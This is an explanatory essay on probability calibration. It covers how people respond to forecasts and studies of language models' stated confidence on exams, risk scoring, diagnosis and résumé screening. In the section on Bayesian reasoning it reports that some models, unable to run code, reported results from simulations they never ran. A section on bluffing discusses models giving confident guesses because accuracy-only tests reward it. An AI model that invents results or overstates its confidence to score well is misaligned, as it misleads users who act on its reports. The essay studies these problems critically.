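Giving readers an accurate probability may not be enough either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 online workers forecasts of rain and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing a predicted chance of repayment. Different groups saw different versions of the forecasts. Recalibration had cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

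People's choices followed the recalibrated forecasts no more closely than the originals. The correlation between forecast and action rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. People also said they trusted both versions about equally.

Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the forecasts to allow for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

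*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With the researchers' value of γ, 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79%, and a stated 5% feels like 11%. They approximately reversed this formula, so a true probability of about 80% would be shown as a higher number. In both experiments, people's actions followed these adjusted forecasts more closely than the unadjusted, calibrated ones.

This does not show that calibration is useless, because a correlation mainly measures whether people are more willing to cancel when the forecast is higher. Recalibrating a forecast hardly changes which days look wetter, so the correlation could stay the same even if better numbers led people to cancel on more of the right days. A higher correlation for the adjusted forecasts does not prove that people made better decisions either. The adjustment pushes numbers towards 0% and 100%, and people may just react more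 to extreme numbers, as the Colorado caseworkers did. It also makes the stated probabilities wrong for anyone who takes them literally.

Fregosi and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. When the labels showed higher confidence for correct advice than for wrong advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When this pattern was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

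This is largely a difference in discrimination, although the researchers call it a difference in calibration. In the first condition, the labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and in the second they were exactly backwards. Nizri and colleagues changed the size of the probabilities but left their order almost intact. The two results are therefore compatible. People can make good use of labels that separate good advice from bad, even if they pay little attention to whether a forecast is 70% or 80%.

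### What a human check can catch

People defer to scores much more in some settings than in others. Spanish police accepted VioGén's rating about 95% of the time, while Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. The jobs are too different to compare strictly, but how much effort it takes to disagree probably matters. A Virginia judge could ignore the recommendation and give an ordinary sentence without explaining why, whereas an Allegheny worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" case. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people relied more on automated advice under time pressure and on complicated tasks, and less after seeing a system repeat a mistake.

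How much a reader should defer to a score depends partly on whether it already accounts for the base rate. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that someone who accepts an AI's suggestion without considering anything else is neglecting the base rate. This fits a doctor who treats every positive test as a diagnosis, but not one who accepts a calibrated probability, which already includes the base rate. A doctor who sees a calibrated 10% risk and lowers it because the disease is rare counts the rarity twice.

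Telling people to trust their own judgement more, or less, won't reveal whether a probability is calibrated. Suppose a tool gives a 20% risk of removal to children whose true risk is 10%. A caseworker who handles 20 such children would see about two removals, not the four the tool predicts. But even if the 20% were correct, she would see two or fewer about one time in five, so she has little reason to suspect the tool. The error would be unmistakable over 500 children, with about 50 removals instead of 100, but someone would have to collect outcomes from the whole agency to notice it.

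## Is a language model's stated confidence accurate?

An agency that wants to know whether its tool's 20% predictions come true only 10% of the time has to wait for the outcomes of hundreds of cases. Language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are easier to check. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, have it state how sure it is each time, and count how often it is right.

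They first have to choose what to treat as its confidence. Suppose someone asks where the mathematician Emmy Noether died, and a model answers, correctly, that it was probably Bryn Mawr, Pennsylvania. With invented figures, four signals could point to quite different levels of confidence:

| Signal | Value |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 30% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 80% |
| Stated number | 95% |
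| Hedging word | "probably" |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these *token probabilities* gives the probability of the exact wording. That probability is only 30% here because the model could also have worded the answer as "Bryn Mawr" alone or "She died in Bryn Mawr". Researchers often avoid this problem with multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. But most users can't see token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got no usable token probabilities from any of the 19 language models they tested.

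Confidence can also be estimated by asking a model the same question many times and measuring how often its answers agree, regardless of how they are worded. For example, if 16 of 20 answers to a question about Emmy Noether name Bryn Mawr and four name Princeton, where she lectured, the agreement is 80%. This takes 20 times as much compute as asking once, and it measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it in all 20 answers.

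A language model generates a stated confidence, whether a number or a hedging word, the same way it generates any other text. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, who work for a company building an alternative to language models, argue that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often it is right itself. Their argument is a reason not to assume that a stated 95% is accurate, but only tests can show how far off it is. Hedging words are even harder to test because people don't agree on what probability a word like "probably" stands for, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility".

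Confidence in an answer is different from the probability of an event. If a bank asks a model whether an applicant will default and gets the answer "no" with 90% confidence, the implied risk of default is 10%. If the answer is "the risk is 30%" with 90% confidence, the estimated risk is still 30%, just as a forecaster can be almost certain that the chance of rain is 30%. Most tests of language models measure confidence in answers to questions with known answers. Good results on those tests don't show that a model can estimate how many borrowers will default.

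### A 2-point error that hides a 30-point one

The usual measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of questions) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

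Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 easy and 200 hard, and always states either 90% or 60%.

| Stated confidence | Easy, right | Hard, right | All, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 380 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 440 of 500 (88%) |
| 60% | 280 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 310 of 500 (62%) |

The answers given at 90% confidence and those given at 60% are each off by 2 points overall, so the expected calibration error is 2 points, which looks excellent. But on the hard questions, only 60% of the answers given at 90% confidence are correct, and only 30% of those given at 60%, an error of 30 points. Slight underconfidence on the easy questions nearly cancels this out in the overall figure. Someone who looks up the easy facts and asks the model only the hard questions would get the 30-point error.

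A model that stated 75% for every question would have an error of zero here, but, like the hospital model that gave every patient a 20% risk, it would have no discrimination. The Brier score takes this into account by averaging the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) over all the answers. A right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum being averaged, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. Lower scores are better, so the model in the table, whose confidence varies with its accuracy, does better at 0.171 than the model that always states 75%, which scores 0.188.

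### How preference training inflated the probabilities

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text. If a phrase continues in a certain way 70% of the time, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 70%. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large pretrained models' token probabilities were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions.

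Companies then train the models further by rewarding replies that people rate highly. That reward doesn't penalise a model for assigning too much probability to its most likely reply. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that this training made calibration worse on a set of exam questions, raising the expected calibration error from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

Kadavath and colleagues had found similar overconfidence and removed most of it with a simple correction. They divided the log odds by 2.5, which lowers 99% to 86% on a question with two options. The training had therefore mostly inflated the probabilities and kept their order fairly intact.

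Newer models reason at length before they answer, and most users see only the confidence the model states. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on a very difficult exam. Later results on the same exam show that calibration has been far from steady in its improvement.

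### Overconfidence on a very hard exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exam of the same name, which now has 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, according to the instructions reproduced in the UK AI Security Institute's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers measure calibration error by squaring the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, averaging them and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more.

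According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the first models tested were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. They must typically have claimed to be about 90% sure of answers that were nearly always wrong.

But the way the organisers chose the questions made the models look more overconfident than they were. A question could qualify only if several leading models failed it. When a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence, it is wrong a tenth of the time. On an exam made up only of the questions it got wrong, it would score zero and look 90 points overconfident. Newer models were not used to select the questions, although they may share some of the older models' mistakes. Some of the official answers are also wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were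 probably incorrect. A model that confidently gives the right answer to one of these questions is marked wrong and counted as overconfident.

The table gives some results from May 2026, listed in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if its stated confidence were always 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
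|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 24% | 67 | 76 |

Calibration errors have fallen since early 2025, partly because the models answer more questions correctly, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Gemini's stated confidence was hardly better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty on every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was much better calibrated, with almost the same accuracy.

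All of these models have successors. The most accurate model on Scale's board now gets 54.8% of the questions right with a calibration error of 39 points, and the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20 points. If both had given 100% confidence for every answer, their errors would have been 45 and 54 points. Scale lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more recent entry. Scale ranks the models by accuracy, although it calls calibration an important measure.

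### Knowing when not to answer

Another way to test a model's confidence is to let it decline to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, a model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so saying "I don't know" doesn't lower the score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier version with different questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

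The published figures for two of these models are enough to work out roughly what they did with the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. That might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but probably not for someone looking up a drug dose.

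Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. For Fable 5.1 the table implies a rate of 22/32, or 69%, although only 22% of its responses were wrong. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs to know how often the model is right when it tries to answer in full, which for Fable 5.1 was about 76% of the time.

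Whether a model declines to answer shows only whether its confidence was below some cut-off, and that cut-off can change between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A model could set its cut-off well and still state confidence levels that are too high.

### Three Claude models and a specialist

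Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 study tested newer models on more ordinary work. In it, 19 language models labelled texts from 18 datasets used in social science, for example by deciding whether a message was polite or a claim was misinformation, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared them with Jev, a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. They had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than every language model. It was better calibrated than 16 of them, but worse than three from Anthropic.

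The table gives each model's result on the median task, using the 15 tasks reserved for the main comparison.

| Model | Expected calibration error | Answers with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.6 points | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.3 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.5 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 15.7 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9 | 74% | 80% |
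| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.3 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3 | 86% | 64% |

The lead over Jev is less certain than it looks in the table. No task had more than 500 texts, the margins of error overlap, and Sonnet 5 falls slightly behind Jev when the answers are split into groups of equal size. The OpenAI and Google models also ran with low reasoning effort, which may have hurt them. But the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

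Ibrahim and Zaki suggest two possible reasons why the Claude models did well. Their training may reward accurate self-assessment, or they may simply be better at the tasks, which leaves less uncertainty to misstate. The second can't explain why they also did better than Google's models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate language model on the median task. Google's models also seem to have given lower confidence to doubtful answers. When the researchers gradually removed the least confident answers, accuracy on the rest was about as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Fable 5.1. Gemini's confidence scores were informative but too high, and a researcher with a few hundred correctly labelled texts could recalibrate them.

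Averages also hide the tasks where a model's confidence is least accurate. On a task about empathy in conversations between people seeking and offering support, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the texts and was right about only 38% of those, close to chance. Its calibration error was 54 points. On a task about Indian English, where the researchers had expected problems, its error was only 6 points, the lowest of any model. Anyone relying on a model's confidence therefore has to test it on the specific task.

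People also disagree about what counts as empathy or politeness, but the study counted only one answer per text as correct. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from labels that another careful reader would have chosen differently.

### Do exams teach models to bluff?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, attributes confident errors partly to pretraining. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

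Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of factual questions. One got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the other got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the first model higher.

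Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it has to be and setting a penalty to match. If it should answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, is above *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. For a cut-off of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50%.

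The argument assumes that developers train or choose models to do well on such tests, and that a model can usefully estimate how likely it is to be right. Both assumptions are plausible, and the rise in net scores since November 2025 fits the idea that a test that penalises guessing changes how models behave. But the models can also answer more questions correctly than before, which would have raised their scores anyway.

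Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected in The Conversation in 2025 that people used to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often declined to give one. If so, better tests alone won't change what companies sell. Some users would surely accept more refusals in exchange for fewer errors, particularly at work, but a company that competes for casual users may not want to risk losing them.

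The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overstated confidence. A model that has to answer every question on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't raise its accuracy score by claiming 95% confidence instead of 30%. Preference training is a more likely cause of overstated confidence, if the people rating replies prefer the ones that sound sure.

### Rewarding the right number

A more direct remedy is to include the stated number in the reward. Mehul Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model states a confidence *q* with each answer and receives

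reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for one answer. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*, so exaggeration and false modesty both cost points. One might worry that the model would deliberately give wrong answers with 0% confidence, which incur no penalty. But with honest confidence the average reward works out at *p*², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

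On questions that require combining facts from several documents, expected calibration error was 37 points after ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers. The new reward reduced it to 3 points with almost no loss of accuracy, and calibration also improved on other datasets. This is strong evidence that models can state their confidence in words without being overconfident, though Vandeventer and colleagues' argument might suggest otherwise.

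Other attempts have improved calibration less. Ibrahim and Zaki tested a small open model whose training raises an option's probability when that option is right more often than predicted, and lowers it when the option is right less often. The training reduced the model's expected calibration error only from 14.4 points to 12.8. Even before this training, the small model was slightly better calibrated than Jev, although it was far less accurate. It almost never gave an answer 90% confidence, and its confidence did little to identify its correct answers.

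## Do language models take base rates into account when they score people?

Tests of stated confidence mostly use questions that already have answers. When a bank asks a language model for the chance that an applicant will default, nobody knows the answer yet, and the request usually omits much of what the probability depends on. It may not say whether one missed payment counts as a default, whether the period is a year or the life of the loan, or how many of the bank's customers default. A conventional credit model gets all this from its training data, which record what happened to particular borrowers over a fixed period. A language model has to fill the gaps from text, and people don't write about borrowers, patients or defendants in proportion to their numbers. For example, a killing by someone on bail gets more news coverage than the thousands of defendants who turn up for their trials.

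Two medical studies suggest that the way people write about cases affects language models' answers. *Counting Clues* (2025) ranked diagnoses by how often each one appears alongside the patient's symptoms in large collections of text. This simple method could match a language model, though that doesn't prove the model works the same way. In *MoBayes* (2026), a language model diagnosing patients on its own did much worse on rare diseases, which the researchers attribute to how seldom medical texts mention them. But a doctor who correctly favours common diseases will also miss more of the rare ones, so this gap alone doesn't show that the model's base rates are wrong.

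### Guessing incomes from census answers

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared language models' probabilities with real outcomes. The researchers gave 17 models ten facts about each person in a large sample from a 2018 US census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. The prompt named the population, because one set of scores can't in general be calibrated for two populations at once. They either calculated the probability from those the model assigned to the answer tokens of a multiple-choice question or asked the model to state it as a number.

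| Model | AUC, multiple choice | Calibration error | AUC, stated number | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 24 points | 0.83 | 5 points |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained only | 0.86 | 20 | 0.82 | 27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-trained | 0.86 | 27 | 0.84 | 25 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-trained | 0.84 | 61 | 0.78 | 33 |

A conventional model trained on 1.5 million people had an AUC of 0.90 and almost no calibration error. The language models, which had seen no examples, came close to it in ranking people, but most of their probabilities were far off. Gemma's multiple-choice answers put nearly everyone's income above $50,000, although only about 37% of people earned that much.

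Pretrained models gave most people a probability near 50%. Instruction training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, pushed the multiple-choice probabilities towards 0% and 100%. For Llama 3 70B, it turned an average underconfidence of 7 points into an overconfidence of 22, without improving how the model ranked people. Asking instruction-trained models for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer usually reduced their calibration error. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the study's five tasks, but a different one each time, so good calibration on income wouldn't justify trusting the same model on another outcome.

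*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, using four models from 2023 and 2024. The typical calibration error across the datasets was 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model's probabilities were often too high or too low for nearly everyone, even when it ranked people well. The models' scores seemed to reflect which characteristics mattered but not how common the outcome was. A user who saw only a good AUC would miss this base-rate error.

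### Newer models and invented companies

Later studies cover newer models but answer narrower questions. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tested five language models on 32 datasets without giving them examples. The medium and large models ranked cases about as well as a specialised model given 16 labelled examples. That is useful to someone with no data, but a bank with thousands of past loans can do much better with a specialised model.

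*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to what the defendants' recorded characteristics already showed. Criminal history usually predicts reoffending, but it didn't in this sample, so a model that relied on the general rule would have made wrong predictions.

With real people, researchers can see whether someone defaulted, but not how likely it was. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoided this problem by inventing companies and writing the rules that decide which ones default, so they could calculate each company's exact probability of default. The base rate was 21.1%. They gave 16 models short descriptions of the companies and 25 examples with known outcomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities on this task.

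The examples give a model only a rough idea of the base rate. A random 25 companies would include about five defaults on average, but three or eight would not be unusual, and those would suggest a base rate of 12% or 32%. More examples improved GPT-5.6 Luna's credit predictions. But when it predicted whether a journal or conference would accept a paper, 50 examples raised its average error from 0.199 to 0.411. (Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every probability is correct. If the true probability is 20%, predicting 50% scores 0.19 and predicting 64% scores 0.41.) Showing a model past cases is therefore not a reliable way to correct its probabilities.

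### A third for every patient

Doctors call the chance that a patient has a disease, before they see a test result, the *pre-test probability*. It starts from the base rate and takes account of the patient's age, symptoms and so on. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, for this probability for 660 hospital patients, based on their vital signs and laboratory results. These are Llama's calibration errors:

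| Condition | Base rate | Token probability | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 43% | 7 points | 28 points |
| Irregular heartbeat | 16% | 21 | 25 |
| Heart failure | 11% | 25 | 77 |

The token probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, so every patient was given about a one-in-three chance of having each condition. The errors in that column mainly reflect how far each condition's base rate is from a third. Sepsis looks well calibrated only because its base rate in this group happened to be close to a third.

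Across both models, the average AUC was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated numbers, no better than chance. Llama's stated numbers were also unstable. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut the error for heart failure from 77 points to 1, far more than that one fact could justify. A conventional model trained on the same kind of data had errors of 2 to 10 points.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a model's next-word probability is not a pre-test probability. Nothing in the prompt ties it to how common heart failure is among similar patients. Both models they tested are old, and the result doesn't show how a current reasoning model would do with the same records.

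GPT-4 did better on written descriptions of typical patients. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave it the cases that Morgan and colleagues had put to 553 American practitioners, and ran each case 100 times (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). The table compares GPT-4's median answers with the ranges supported by research.

| Case | GPT-4 before test | Research | GPT-4 after positive test | Research |
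|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 1% | 0.2–0.3% | 8% | 3–9% |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 3% | 1–4% | 69% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection | 26% | 0–1% | 90% | 0–8% |

Before the test, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' in all four cases. After a positive result, GPT-4 did much better than they did on the breast cancer case, about the same on the pneumonia and heart cases, and worse on the urinary case. The urinary question included a mention of an infection, but some practitioners noticed, as GPT-4 didn't, that the patient only had harmless bacteria.

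GPT-4's breast cancer answer was right partly by luck, because two errors partly offset each other. It started from a base rate about four times too high, then multiplied the odds by less than 9, when the research ranges in the table imply a factor of at least 10 and probably more. For the heart patient, it started from a reasonable 3% but multiplied the odds by 72, when the exercise test justifies a factor of less than 3. A model can therefore start from a reasonable base rate and still get the probability badly wrong by giving the test result too much weight.

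### Stated and unstated base rates

Rodman and colleagues also included a textbook statistics problem that gave the base rate and had a correct answer of 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, and the practitioners' was 95%. Language models are much better at using a base rate that the question gives than at supplying one that it leaves out.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. Reasoning at length before answering also helps a lot. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins, told models how common each family was and how likely each laboratory result would be, and asked them to identify a protein's family. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right family was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian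 procedure. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the procedure.

A harder version of the problem had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Models correctly identified the need for one, but when they couldn't run code, they sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its answers nearly matched the correct probabilities.

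*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required models to find the frequencies themselves in a list of past cases. When each case had at most one characteristic, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right probabilities and made the best decisions every time, provided they could reason first. They made errors when each case had three or five characteristics. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because similar cases could be grouped in more than one way, and the models' answers fitted another grouping better.

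The results are weaker when a model has to supply the population figures from memory. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' estimates were about as accurate as those from a random sample of five people. On health questions, OpenAI's o4-mini beat a sample of five 74% of the time, but a sample of 30 only 38% of the time. A clinic with a few dozen suitable records can therefore usually expect a better estimate from them than from a model of that generation. The models' confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy.

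Models do much better when they are given comparable cases. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models were given the success rates of similar software agents and estimated how often another agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 points. But software agents are easier to compare than patients or defendants, and few people asking about one patient will supply 20 similar cases.

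The assumptions behind a model's answers can change with the order of the questions. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. Both models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, which makes it certain that the doctor was the surgeon. Claude always put the probability that the doctor was the surgeon at 100% when it gave that estimate first, but its median answer was 95% when it gave the probability first.

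Both models also condemned a person who reasoned from base rates about men and women, even though they had reasoned the same way themselves. A model used in hiring or lending may likewise treat the same base rate as evidence in one request and as prejudice in another.

A cautious model could ask for the missing base rate. The closest evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). Small models were trained to notice when a request didn't say how bad a false alarm or a miss would be, and they learned to point out what was missing instead of choosing an action. The same training might teach them to ask how common an event is, but the study always had them give a probability, whether or not they knew the base rate.

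### A résumé that scores 60

Studies of language models that grade job applicants don't yet show whether the scores are calibrated, because they don't track how people do in the job. They test whether a model prefers the better-qualified applicant. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models don't do this consistently and don't reliably decline to choose between equally qualified applicants.

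Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four open models grade 210 artificial résumés from 0 to 100 and separately decide whether to shortlist each one. They then looked for the cut-off score that best reproduced each model's shortlisting decisions.

| Model | Best cut-off | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 92% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 80% |
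| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the cut-off's accuracy on shortlisted résumés and its accuracy on rejected ones. A résumé that scored 60 would pass with MiniMax but fail with DeepSeek. An employer that changed models but kept its cut-off could start rejecting many more people, even though its requirements hadn't changed.

The scores responded to qualifications more than the decisions did. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. They call the scores poorly calibrated because the cut-offs differ between models. Calibration can also mean that scores agree with outcomes, which the study didn't measure.

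### A 90% risk in a clinic where 2% are ill

Suppose a clinic asks a language model how likely it is that a patient has a disease that 2% of the clinic's patients have. The prompt includes the records of ten patients with the disease and ten without it, and the model answers 90%. If the model used that even split as its base rate, correcting for the actual 2% rate lowers the answer to 15.5%.

But the correction requires knowing the base rate behind the original answer, and nobody can look that up for a language model. The model may have used a base rate it learned from medical texts instead of the even split.

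| Base rate behind the 90% | Implied likelihood ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 15.5% |
| 20% | 36 | 42% |
| 2% | 441 | 90% |

It is safer to include the 2% base rate in the request and have the model do the whole calculation, which current reasoning models can usually manage. Supplying the base rate doesn't correct errors in how the model weighs the evidence. If the model multiplies the odds by 72 when the test result justifies a factor of 3, it will give a probability of 60% instead of 6%, even with the correct base rate.

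Using the right base rate does not make weak evidence stronger. With a likelihood ratio of 9, about 85% of the patients flagged at this clinic would be healthy, however accurately the model reported their risk. The ratio would have to be above 49 for a flagged patient to be more likely ill than healthy. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at every cut-off the same. It applies this result to violent re-arrest before trial, where base rates are typically 2% to 5% and most flags from a tool like COMPAS would be wrong.

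The clinic also has to say which patients its base rate describes. Suppose 2% of all its patients have the disease, but 10% of those with a cough do. If the clinic supplies the 10% rate and the patient's record also mentions a cough, a model that treats the cough as new evidence will count it twice and raise its risk estimate to about 38%.

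## What happens to a language model's confidence on its way to a decision?

Even when a language model's probability is right, whoever acts on its answer may never see that probability. Suppose a hospital has a language model examine a chest X-ray that shows an unusually large space behind the breastbone, and the model estimates a 55% chance that the patient has COPD, a chronic lung disease.

| Step | What the next reader gets |
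|---|---|
| Model's probability | COPD 55%, other causes 45% |
| Written answer | The enlarged space may be due to COPD, among other causes |
| Summary by a second model | The enlarged space is due to COPD |
| Entry in the patient's record | Diagnosis: COPD |
| Booking program | Appointment at the COPD clinic |

The first step replaces a number with "may", which one reader could take as 20% and another as 70%. The second model drops the "may". The record has a field for the diagnosis but none for uncertainty, so the booking program treats this patient like one whose COPD is certain. A doctor who opens the record a year later has little reason to look for another cause of the symptoms.

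Hedging words can mislead even when they reach the person making the decision. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models and people can attach different probabilities to the same word. For example, if a financial tool calls a recovery "likely", the user may think it less probable than the model estimated.

### What readers take from an answer

Most chatbot users see only text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

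| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers could barely tell which answers were right. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. That may be partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect more. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

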